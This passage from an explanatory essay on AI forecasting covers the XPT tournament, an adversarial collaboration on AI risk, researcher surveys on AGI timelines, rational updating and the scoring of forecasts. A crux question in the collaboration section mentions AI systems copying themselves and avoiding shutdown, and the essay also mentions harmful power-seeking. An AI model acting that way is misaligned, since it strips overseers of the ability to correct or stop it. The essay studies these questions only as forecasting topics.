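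Training cost is also a problematic example because it was picked after the result was known, and it is memorable because the forecasts missed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found experts and superforecasters about equally accurate across the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

### Eight weeks on one question

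When the tournament's results came out, the blogger Scott Alexander suggested that participants had not had enough time. Many had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and they had to consider them alongside a dozen other subjects. By then the Forecasting Research Institute had already run a follow-up with fewer people and a single main topic. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why.

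The debate ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023 with 22 participants. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 in the "concerned" group were all domain experts, recommended by people in the Effective Altruism community and by staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Both groups read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

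The main question concerned risk rather than timing. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

The two groups moved about equally little in odds, though in percentage points only the concerned group seems to have moved. The concerned group's shift from 25% to 20% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 to 4, and the sceptics' shift from 0.10% to 0.12% takes a ratio of about 6 to 5. To reach 20%, a sceptic at 0.12% would need evidence about 200 times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, and it's hard to think of an argument that strong.

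Some of this small movement had causes other than persuasion. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them attributed the change to the attention that policymakers and the public began paying to AI risk after GPT-4's release. The organisers had also chosen participants for their strong disagreement, and groups chosen for extreme answers tend to move back towards the middle when they answer again.

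The groups agreed almost exactly on one timeline question. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. Yet their estimates of the risk from AI differed by more than a hundredfold. Superforecasters who think AI is very unlikely to destroy humanity don't necessarily expect advanced AI to arrive late.

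They may still have disagreed about when in the century it would arrive, since 90% by 2100 fits a median year of 2040 or 2070 equally well. They differed much more on the year by which they would agree that AI had displaced humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics thought that AI would also need strong physical abilities to have severe effects, and that a long tail of tasks would still require people. A forecaster can therefore expect AI to outthink people this century but not to take over for another four centuries, so her "AI timeline" depends on which event is meant.

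### What a crux is worth

The collaboration's main task was to find cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's mind about a bigger question. The organisers mostly wanted cruxes that would resolve by 2030, because waiting until 2100 to find out who was right is impractical.

To measure what a crux is worth, a forecaster gives three numbers: the chance that the crux event happens, her forecast for the big question if it does, and her forecast if it doesn't. They have to average out to her present forecast:

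present forecast = P(event) × forecast if it happens + P(no event) × forecast if it doesn't

In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, a concerned participant puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%. She thinks some event has a 20% chance of happening by 2030. If it happens, she will lower her forecast to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, she will raise it to 29.7%. The average, weighted by probability, is 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%, which matches her current forecast, as it should. Her forecast will either fall by 18.8 points or rise by 4.7, so she expects it to move by about 7.5 points on average, without knowing in which direction.

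That may sound like a lot, but we can compare it with the most anyone could learn, which is whether the catastrophe will happen. A common measure of uncertainty about a yes-or-no question with probability p is its entropy:

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

At 25%, her uncertainty is 0.811. After the crux resolves, it will be 0.335 or 0.878, which averages to 0.769 with the same 20% and 80% weights. The crux therefore removes 0.042 on average, about 5% of what an all-knowing oracle would remove. In the collaboration, at least half the participants in each group had a crux at least 5–10% as informative as an oracle's answer.

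A question can be informative to both sides without bringing them together. Suppose the question is whether evaluators will find a dangerous ability in an AI system by 2030. In this invented example, the concerned forecaster gives that a 40% chance and the sceptic 10%:

| | Concerned | Sceptic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of catastrophe now | 25% | 1% | 24 points |
| If evaluators find the ability | 34% | 5.5% | 28.5 points |
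| If they don't | 19% | 0.5% | 18.5 points |

If the finding has a 25% probability, halfway between the two forecasters' estimates, the expected gap is 0.25 × 28.5 + 0.75 × 18.5 = 21 points, three points smaller than it is now. Each forecaster expects the gap to shrink because they expect the other to be surprised. The concerned forecaster, using her own probability for the finding, expects her forecast to stay at 25% on average and the sceptic's to rise to 2.5%. The sceptic, using his, expects his forecast to stay at 1% on average and hers to fall to 20.5%.

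If they had agreed about how likely the finding was, and her forecast would have stayed above his whether or not it occurred, the expected gap between them would not have changed. Each person's forecast, averaged over the two outcomes, has to equal their present forecast, so the average gap has to equal the present gap. A crux can therefore be expected to narrow a gap like this one only if the two people also disagree about what will happen in the next few years. XPT's experts and superforecasters often agreed about short-term AI developments while disagreeing about extinction, so there are few good cruxes to find.

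The best short-term question that the 22 participants found in eight weeks was close to the invented example. It asked whether METR, or a similar group, would find before 2030 that an AI system could do things like copy itself autonomously and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, learning the answer should on average reduce the gap from 22.7 points to 21.5, or about 5%.

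Most of the other highly ranked cruxes mattered to only one side. The concerned group's cruxes tended to be about alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The sceptics' cruxes were about new lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power harmfully. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities, which dominate arguments about timelines, weren't strong cruxes for either group. But these were cruxes about risk, and the same evidence could matter much more to forecasts about timelines. In the later pilot study by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters who imagined AI beating human researchers on month-long projects more than doubled the probability they gave to a sharp acceleration in AI progress.

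### Why so few people moved

The two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, during the collaboration and afterwards, which is moderately good evidence that they understood each other. Sceptics who were still unconvinced after 80 hours had probably heard the other side's arguments.

Different starting assumptions explain more of the disagreement. The sceptics tended to reason that the world usually changes slowly, so humanity is unlikely to go extinct rapidly. The concerned group reasoned that other species have often died out when a more intelligent one arrived, as many large mammals did when people spread across the continents. In a sense, both groups used historical base rates, but they reached opposite answers because they chose different comparison cases. More data about either set of cases can't settle which set AI belongs to.

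The groups also disagreed about what counts as evidence. The concerned participants gave weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments were much use for forecasting and wanted real demonstrations. Another theoretical argument won't resolve this disagreement, because it is about method. Multiplying the probabilities of each step gives sceptics some reason for caution, but it can also make almost anything look improbable.

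Distrust of the other side's expertise may also have contributed, but its effect is harder to judge. Superforecasters could point out that the experts had no forecasting record, and experts could reply that a record on short-range political questions is weak evidence of skill at forecasting AI. The most suggestive finding is that one of the more informative cruxes for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds by 2030, which means participants expected to learn more from their own side. This could be conformity, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants would take a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of surprising new evidence.

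Weak incentives are another plausible cause, but neither study varied the rewards, so we can't measure their effect. Nobody can pay a prize in 2023 for being right about 2100, and a forecaster who doesn't change her forecast won't be embarrassed by it for decades. Incentives are somewhat better for timeline forecasts. Someone who gives AGI an even chance by 2030 will soon be rewarded or have to explain her forecast, whereas someone who says 2070 is about as safe from correction as the forecasters of catastrophe.

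Small changes in belief also occur in fields other than AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in such projects whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported some change, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. One scholar in the last group called it the wrong question, because science is about theory and evidence, and scientists' prior beliefs are irrelevant. That objection doesn't apply to AGI forecasts, which have to start from somebody's prior beliefs.

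## How forecasts moved between 2016 and 2026

A few months of debate changed few forecasts, but over several years AI researchers as a group have changed theirs considerably. In 2016 they gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, by 2061. By the end of 2024 that date had moved 19 years earlier, to 2042. Researchers saw new AI systems, alarming headlines and vivid predictions during those years, so the change has no single obvious cause.

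### Four surveys of AI researchers

The longest consistent series comes from AI Impacts, which has asked about HLMI four times. Grace and colleagues give the results of the first three surveys. AI Impacts ran the fourth in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, reports its main figures. The table also shows the date for full automation of labour (FAOL), which asks about every occupation instead of every task:

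| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI by | Years away | 50% chance of FAOL by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 |
| June to August 2022 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

Portfolio puts the 2022 date at 2059. The difference is probably due to rounding, because AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) originally reported a wait of 36.6 years, which would end in early 2059.

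The forecast date for HLMI moved by one year in six years, then by 13 years in about 15 months, then by five years in the next 14 months. The latest answers were 21 months old when AI Impacts published them, so the forecast of 2042 that appeared in the news in autumn 2026 was made before the events of 2025 and 2026.

The standstill before 2022 is surprising, since those years included GPT-3 and much other progress. On more concrete questions, researchers even gave later dates than before. Their date for FAOL moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022. Of the 18 narrower tasks in the 2016 survey, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel, 15 had later dates in the newer surveys and three had earlier ones. We can't tell whether opinion swung one way and back between 2016 and 2022. Other researchers ran a follow-up in 2019, but AI Impacts warns that they reworded many questions,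 including the definition of HLMI.

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) surveyed 170 people in 2012 and 2013 and got a median of 2040 for HLMI. This is 21 years earlier than the 2016 figure, but the two aren't comparable, so the gap is not evidence that experts pushed their forecasts back. Müller and Bostrom defined HLMI as a machine that can do *most* professions at least as well as a typical human, which is much easier than doing every task better and more cheaply, as AI Impacts requires. They also reported the median answer, whereas AI Impacts averages everyone's probability curves.

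Their result also depended heavily on who took part. The largest group, 72 people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence in Oxford, had a median of 2040. The other three groups had medians between 2048 and 2050. With fewer people from the Oxford conferences, the survey's overall date could have been several years later, even if no one had changed their forecast.

### New opinions or new people

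The same problem could affect the AI Impacts surveys, because each one goes to people who published in the previous year. The 2023 survey also added four venues. Grace and colleagues found that authors from the new venues had similar opinions to those from the original two, so the expansion can't explain a 13-year drop.

Newcomers to the field could have shifted the average even at the original venues, but only if they disagreed sharply with everyone else. Suppose the average respondent in 2022 gave HLMI a 42% chance of arriving by 2047. In 2023 the average was 50%. If 30% of the 2023 respondents were new and the rest hadn't changed their minds, the newcomers' average would have had to be about 69% (0.7 × 42% + 0.3 × 69% ≈ 50%). That would be a very large gap between people who publish at the same conferences, so newcomers probably explain only a small part of the drop.

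Response rates are a more serious concern for the latest survey. They fell from 17% in 2022 to 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024, when the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies. The organisers kept 1,580 of those replies after removing people they had invited by mistake. When a smaller share of people reply, the result can depend more on who chose to respond.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods argues that people's opinions have little influence on whether they take part. The 2023 invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey. One known imbalance makes the forecast dates too late, because people who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI sooner than others did but were only 84% as likely to reply as the average researcher.

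Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented as well, because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its sample. If these researchers expect HLMI earlier than academics do, which seems likely, their declining share of the sample would have pushed the forecast date later. The real change in opinion between 2023 and 2024 might then be larger than five years.

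The headline date is open to some doubt because of how it is calculated. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the organisers must make judgement calls when they fit a curve to each person's answers and when they combine the curves. These choices affect the change between surveys less than the dates themselves, provided the organisers make the same choices each time. The drop in 2023 was also visible despite the effect of question format. Even people who answered in the format that produces later dates put HLMI 34 years away, which was sooner than the combined forecast from the year before.

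Most of the 13-year drop therefore looks like a real change in what researchers thought.

### After ChatGPT

OpenAI launched ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. In the same period, thousands of people signed two open letters about the dangers of AI, and governments began to discuss regulating it. ChatGPT was both evidence about AI and the main cause of the publicity, so a researcher who forecast an earlier date for HLMI might have been reacting to what the new systems could do, to the excitement about them, or to both.

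Grace and colleagues also asked about 32 narrower tasks in both years. On average, the forecast dates for those tasks moved only one year earlier, and 11 of them moved later. The HLMI forecast moved 13 years earlier, or about a third of the remaining wait. Most of the tasks were already expected within roughly ten years, so their dates had less room to move, but a one-year change is still proportionally smaller than the change for HLMI.

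We might have expected the reverse if researchers were reacting mainly to measured abilities, since it is easier to judge from a chatbot when AI will write a good history essay than when it will automate all human work. The pattern could mean that researchers overreacted in their forecasts about the distant future but not in those about tasks they understood. It could also be a sensible response to a system that did many different things without special training for each, because evidence of generality should affect forecasts of HLMI more than forecasts of any single task.

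Researchers' answers to some questions about AI did not change. The median probability they gave to extremely bad outcomes was the same in 2023 as in 2016, even though the open letters were about danger. Some argue that AI will set off an "intelligence explosion" by taking over research. The median researcher gave this argument an "even chance" of being broadly correct in both 2022 and 2023. A general change of mood in the field would probably have affected these answers too.

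This is fairly weak evidence. The "even chance" option covered 41% to 60%, so it could have hidden a considerable change. People also like round numbers when they estimate risks, so a median can stay at 5% for years and then jump, as it did in December 2024, to 10% on one general question about extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. The intelligence explosion in the question happens after HLMI arrives, so a researcher could expect HLMI much sooner without changing her answer.

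### The same people asked twice

When the same people answer the same question twice, changes in the sample can't account for the difference. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP asked its panelists how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute used the Technological Richter Scale, which the writer Nate Silver devised to rank technologies from 1 to 10. The top levels are:

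| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Technology of the decade | Credit cards |
| 8 | Technology of the century | Electricity |
| 9 | Technology of the millennium | Agriculture |
| 10 | Technology of the epoch | The rise of humans |

Panelists divided 100% probability among the levels. In spring 2026 the average expert gave 35% to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10, which leaves 30% for level 7 and below. A person's expected level is the sum of each level multiplied by its probability.

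The Institute compared the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who completed both surveys. Over about nine months, the experts' average expected level rose by 0.20, from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose by 0.39, from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's rose by only 0.07. The first two increases are noticeable but modest. An increase of 0.20 is what we would see if everyone moved 20 percentage points from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century", or 10 points from the decade to the millennium.

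Individual forecasts also moved a lot in both directions, which the averages don't show. While 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% (about 40 people) rose by more than a full level and 11% (about 29) fell by more than one. A full level is the difference between credit cards and electricity, so about a quarter of participants gave a very different answer the second time. Many of them lowered their forecasts during a period when AI systems were improving quickly.

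Some of that movement may be noise. Few people who divide 100% among several levels could give the same answer nine months later, even if they had learned nothing new. To measure the noise, the Institute would have to ask some panelists again after a few days. Noise would tend to cancel out in the averages, though, so it would explain the individual swings better than the overall rise.

The share of experts who considered "technology of the century" the most likely outcome grew from 38% to 53%, a larger change than in the averages. This measure can exaggerate small revisions. For example, an expert who gives level 7 a 34% chance and level 8 a 33% chance, then swaps the two, has changed her most likely level but barely changed her forecast.

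The question measures impact by a fixed date, so it is only indirect evidence about timelines. A panelist might move her AGI date from 2038 to 2034 but leave her answer at level 8 because she expects companies to adopt it slowly. Another might raise her answer because today's systems are spreading faster than she expected, without changing her AGI date. LEAP has published its detailed AGI question only once so far, so there are no earlier answers to compare with its median of 2050.

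### A date that moved the other way

The forecasting site Metaculus records forecasts more frequently. On July 26, 2026, its median date for "weakly general AI" was August 2028, later than it had been in August 2025. Yet over the same period, the longest 50% time horizon METR had measured for an AI system rose from just over two hours to at least 12.

Over a longer period, Metaculus forecasts had moved in the same direction as the surveys. According to Sarma and colleagues, the forecasts for weaker and stronger versions of AGI had gone from about 50 years away to about five by 2025. The recent delay reverses only a small part of that change.

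The rules for deciding when the milestone has arrived may explain part of it. The question Metaculus opened in 2020 required a single system to hold a conversation convincing enough to win a particular prize, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old video game, Montezuma's Revenge, from a limited amount of play. A model could improve enormously at programming without getting any closer to passing the video game test, and somebody would still have to run all the tests on the same system.

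A forecaster might think that today's models could already pass every required test, but give only a 30% chance each year that someone will check. Her median would stay about two years away and would move a year later for each year that nobody checked, even with no bad news about AI. The stronger Metaculus milestone, whose median was October 2032, has a similar problem because it includes a robotics test, and a language model's benchmark scores are weak evidence of progress in robotics.

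The rules can't be the whole explanation, however, because forecasters who used quite different definitions also moved their dates later in 2025.

### What individual forecasters did

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks forecasts by 13 named people, Metaculus and FutureSearch itself, which sells AI research and forecasting tools. Each had published at least two dated forecasts of roughly the same milestone, when AI can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. The 13 include the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind and three of the *AI 2027* writers, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen.

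From 2023 to early 2025, most of the forecasters moved their dates earlier. During 2025, only Benjamin Todd did so, while several others moved theirs later. Everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

The comparison shows how individuals changed their forecasts, which the AI Impacts surveys can't show. But FutureSearch acknowledges that some of these people's definitions match its own only loosely, and that the ranges around their dates are approximate. It also rounded the forecasts to four points in time, so one from January 2026 could appear under "late 2025". The last two points are only a few months apart, so this rounding could put a revision in the wrong period.

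Selection is a bigger problem for the claim that everyone moved earlier in 2026, because the claim covers only those who updated. Someone who considered the latest results and kept her date had less reason to publish, so the claim would leave her out.

The agreement is also less striking than it seems, because these forecasters read the same papers, use the same models and often know one another. One impressive system could have moved them all. If ten people each tossed a coin to decide whether to move earlier or later, the chance that all ten would move in the same direction is only 1 in 512, but that figure applies only to independent decisions.

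FutureSearch explains the reversals with a story about three periods. People came to expect AGI sooner in the ChatGPT era, later when xAI, Meta and Google's Gemini were prominent, and sooner again in the Anthropic era. The story fits the dates, but someone could have told one that fit equally well if the forecasts had moved differently. The post doesn't test whether these companies' products caused the changes.

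### Spotting too much or too little reaction

The FutureSearch writer ends by admitting they feel they know which way the next update will go. A perfectly rational forecaster would be mistaken to feel this, because her probability today must equal the weighted average of the probabilities she might hold tomorrow, as in the calculation for cruxes. She can expect to change her mind, but not in a particular direction.

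This rule applies to the probability of a fixed event, such as AGI by the end of 2028. It doesn't apply to a median year, which can drift predictably. Suppose a forecaster at the start of 2026 holds the views in the middle column, and learns nothing during the year except whether the milestone has arrived:

| Arrival | Chance at the start of 2026 | Chance at the end of 2026, if it hasn't arrived |
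|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 30% | – |
| 2027 | 15% | 21% |
| 2028 | 10% | 14% |
| 2029 | 10% | 14% |
| Later or never | 35% | 50% |

Her median year starts at 2028. There is a 70% chance that 2026 will pass without the milestone, in which case her median will move to 2029. So she can rationally predict that she will probably move her median later. Her probability of arrival by the end of 2028 still follows the rule, because it starts at 55% and either falls to 36% or rises to 100%, which gives a weighted average of 55%. People who gave AGI a good chance of arriving very soon should therefore have pushed their median years back a little as 2025 went by, even if the news was roughly what they expected.

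With enough forecasts of fixed events, we can look for patterns in the revisions. Revisions tend to continue in the same direction when people react too little to each piece of news, because they have to catch up later, and to reverse when people react too much. The surveyed AI researchers seem to react too little, since their HLMI date moved earlier three times in a row, and the named forecasters seem to react too much. But three revisions would all go in the same direction a quarter of the time if each were equally likely to go either way, and the surveys reached different people each time.

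*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) develops a test that compares how much a forecaster's probability moves, in either direction, with how much her uncertainty falls. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in her probability over time. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is her current probability. It is largest at 50% and zero when she is sure either way.

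For a rational forecaster the two are equal on average. Let p be her probability now and q her probability after the next piece of news, and write E for the average over everything the news might be. Because E[q] = p:

expected movement = E[(q − p)²] = E[q²] − p²

expected fall in uncertainty = p(1 − p) − E[q(1 − q)] = E[q²] − p²

A forecaster who keeps changing her mind should, on average, become more certain. If she swings back and forth for years and remains just as unsure, she is probably reacting to things that aren't informative. A forecaster who regularly becomes nearly certain with hardly any movement is probably reacting too little to each piece of news or starting too close to 50%.

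Take someone who forecasts AGI by 2035 five times, at 20%, 40%, 25%, 50% and 35%:

| Change | Movement |
|---|---|
| 20% to 40% | 0.0400 |
| 40% to 25% | 0.0225 |
| 25% to 50% | 0.0625 |
| 50% to 35% | 0.0225 |
| Total | 0.1475 |

Her uncertainty rose from 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 to 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.2275, so the reduction in uncertainty that the test measures is −0.0675. Her forecast moved a lot, and her uncertainty should have fallen by about as much.

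This path looks like overreaction but doesn't prove it, because movement and uncertainty reduction are equal only on average. A rational person could happen to receive strong evidence for early AGI, then strong evidence against it, then more in favour. In other possible futures, her forecast would have fallen steadily from 20% to 15%, 10%, 5% and zero, giving movement of only 0.01 while her uncertainty fell by 0.16. Steady paths like this offset the volatile ones in the average, but we observe only one path.

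Using the test properly requires many unrelated events. Asking a hundred people about AGI by 2035 wouldn't provide a hundred independent tests, since they would all be reacting to the same news about the same event. LEAP is better suited because its panelists answer dozens of questions about different subjects, and the Institute could repeat some of those questions until they resolve. It would still have to allow for careless answers. A panelist whose belief stays at 35% but who alternates between writing 30% and 40% adds 0.01 of movement with each switch.

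### Worries that people can see coming

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied the rule about predictable changes in his 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk*. He argued that people can accept an argument about future AI in the abstract without believing it at a gut level until they see the systems, and then grow more worried when the systems they had expected arrive. Anyone who can foresee becoming more worried should already be more worried now.

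Carlsmith was writing about danger, but the argument works for dates as well. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 25% chance by 2035. She also thinks there is a 70% chance that by 2030 AI agents will reliably complete projects that take people months. If they do, she expects to raise her forecast to 60%, and if they don't, to lower it to 10%. Her forecast today should then be:

0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%

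Her 25% is too low to be consistent with her other beliefs, but she could fix this by changing any of three numbers. She could raise her present forecast to 45%, decide that 60% would be an overreaction to month-long projects, or decide that she is too confident about getting them by 2030. If she expects to be swept up in excitement when they arrive, she has a good reason to distrust the 60%.

Narratives have a legitimate use in testing whether a forecast is consistent. Readers of a scenario such as *AI 2027* can imagine seeing particular events and consider what they would then believe about the next stage. If the answer doesn't fit their present forecast, they have found a mistake without learning any new facts. But a vivid scene may raise the imagined forecast more than the real event should.

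### Separating the data from the story

These series can't show how much of the change came from data and how much from the accompanying story. ChatGPT became famous as soon as people could try it, so its abilities and its fame could have affected forecasts at the same time. LEAP's panelists saw nine months of benchmark results, products and arguments between their two answers. Metaculus records the date each person chose but not the reason. Surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models all moved towards earlier dates, which Sarma and colleagues regard as a stronger signal because the methods are independent. But the people behind all three follow the same news, so their agreement can't separate the effect of the data from that of the story either.

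The effects of narratives and data came closest to being separable in 2025. In April, *AI 2027* gave readers a detailed story about early AGI with relatively little new measurement. Over the year, nearly all the forecasters in FutureSearch's comparison who changed their dates moved them later. We would expect such a story to move dates earlier, so this is some evidence against a large effect on these experienced forecasters, although three of them had helped write the story and the others might have moved even later without it.

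Comparing forecasts made shortly before and after a single event would give cleaner evidence. METR added its Mythos measurement to its chart three days before LEAP's spring survey closed, so the Institute could compare the timelines of panelists who answered just before the addition with those of panelists who answered just after. The late answers may be few, and people who leave a survey until the last weekend may differ from those who reply promptly. The Institute could get better evidence by asking the same panelists every week for their probability of AGI by a fixed date and recording what they had read since the previous survey.

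## How accurate the forecasts have been

Revised forecasts aren't necessarily more accurate, and the only way to find out is to compare them with what happened. Researchers would have to wait decades to check a forecast of AGI by 2050, so they score people on questions that resolve sooner, such as how well AI systems will do on particular tests. On those questions, experts and superforecasters have underestimated progress more often than they have overestimated it.

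XPT participants' most striking miss was on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the best school-age mathematicians. In 2022, they forecast when an AI system would win a gold medal. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The 2025 systems all failed the sixth problem, which is usually the hardest. A year later, several AI systems earned perfect scores, according to the forum post *Hurtling through 2026*.

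### Scoring a probability

Forecasting researchers mostly use two scores, and a lower number is better on both:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

logarithmic score = −ln(probability given to what happened)

The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If we treat each group's figure as one person's forecast, the Olympiad result gives these scores:

| Forecast | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
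|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (2.3%) | 0.95 | 3.8 |
| Domain experts (8.6%) | 0.84 | 2.5 |
| Someone who said 50% | 0.25 | 0.7 |

The worst possible Brier score is 1, so by that measure both groups did very badly, and almost equally badly. The logarithmic score separates them more because it depends on the ratio between their probabilities, and the experts' probability was 3.7 times the superforecasters'. It also has no upper limit, so a forecaster who had given AI gold a probability of zero would have received an infinite logarithmic score but a Brier score of 1.

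Neither score gives forecasters a reason to exaggerate or hedge. Suppose someone believes an event has probability q but reports p. Her expected Brier score is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

She can't change the last term, which reflects her own uncertainty, but she can reduce the first term to zero by reporting exactly what she believes.

One question can't show whether a forecaster is calibrated, meaning that her probabilities match how often the events occur, so that about a tenth of the events she calls 10% likely happen. Someone who makes 40 unrelated forecasts of 2.3% should expect about one of the events to occur, and the Olympiad result could have been that one. We need more questions to tell bad luck from bad judgement.

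### Four measures of AI progress

XPT also asked about three benchmarks for language models. MATH consists of competition problems, MMLU of multiple-choice exams in many subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long passages. The Institute reports how much probability each group gave to the results that AI systems achieved:

| Measure | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
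| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Because a test score can take many values, the benchmark figures make most sense as the probability forecasters gave to a score at least as high as the actual one. Half of all results should land above a calibrated forecaster's median, so her average over many questions would be about 50%, not 100%. On this reading, the experts' forecast for QuALITY was nearly perfect, and their misses on MATH and MMLU were ordinary. The superforecasters did much worse, with three of the four results in the top tenth of their forecast distributions.

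How much this counts against them depends on how closely the four results are related. If the results were independent, the superforecasters' own figures would imply this chance of all four being at least as good as they were:

0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 1 in 32,000

If the four results were independent, the chance of seeing all of them would be 1 in 500 for the experts. But better language models raise all the scores at once. If the four measures always rose and fell together, the chance would equal that of the least likely result, which is 1 in 43 for the superforecasters and 1 in 12 for the experts. The actual chance is somewhere in between. The four results give some reason to suspect that superforecasters were too cautious about AI, but they are much weaker evidence than four independent failures would be.

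The same tournament produced large misses in the other direction. Participants expected too much of climate technology:

| Measure in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity | $4.50 per kg | $3.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

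The forecasters weren't pessimistic about technology in general. In both fields, the domain experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. The experts may therefore have done better on AI partly because specialists tend to be optimistic about their own field, and not only because they knew more.

### Why simple rules did so well

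Across the 38 resolved questions, the most and least accurate XPT groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median XPT participant, about the distance from the 50th percentile to the 3rd.

Yet individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The Institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

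When an event is unlikely, a crude no-change rule will usually outscore a well-informed forecaster. Suppose a disaster has a 4% chance of happening by 2024. The forecaster gives it 4%, and the rule gives it 0%. If nothing happens, she gets a Brier score of 0.0016 and the rule gets a perfect 0. If the disaster happens, she gets 0.92 and the rule gets 1. Her score is slightly better on average (0.0384 against 0.04), but the rule scores better 96 times out of 100. In a small set of questions where no disaster happens, the rule will therefore look more accurate.

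The no-change rule can't have done well on the AI benchmarks. Participants expected scores to rise, but by too little, so a forecast of no change was even further off. The trend rule is harder to judge because its forecast depends on which trend it extends. On MATH, the best score jumped from about 7% to 50% when Google released results for its Minerva model in the summer of the tournament. The trend before Minerva was nearly flat, while a straight line through the jump would soon have passed 100%. The rules' success over all 38 questions is therefore no reason to expect AI benchmark scores to stay the same.

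The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. It may have beaten the no-change rule, though the evidence is weak, and it didn't beat the trend. Combining forecasts helps because one person's overestimate cancels another's underestimate, but it can't remove an error that nearly everyone makes, as happened with AI progress.

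*Long range subjective probability* (2016) recounts that in Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*, experts forecasting within their own field struggled to do better than experts from other fields. They also struggled to beat base rates on economic indicators and changes of leader or policy. Most of those questions resolved within five years, which is short compared with a typical AGI forecast.

### An earlier warning

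Forecasters had already been too low on MATH and MMLU before XPT ended. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley whose group created MATH, opened a contest to predict the best scores on four benchmarks. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for $5,000 in prizes per question, spread over four years. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports the first results:

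| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 68% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Recognising images altered to fool AI | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The MATH result came out on the day the forecasting question resolved. If the deadline had been one day earlier, the forecast would have been slightly too high instead of far too low. A single benchmark score on one date can therefore mislead readers about how well a forecaster understands the pace of progress.

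The contest also made it hard to express uncertainty, because Hypermind's website limited how wide a forecast could be. Eli Lifland, who took part and later co-wrote *AI 2027*, thought there was a 40% chance that the MMLU result would have fallen within his 90% range without the limit. But he called his MATH forecast poor and was 90% sure that the result would have exceeded his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record, for a separate forecast without the limit. The score that AI reached in 2022 was around the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

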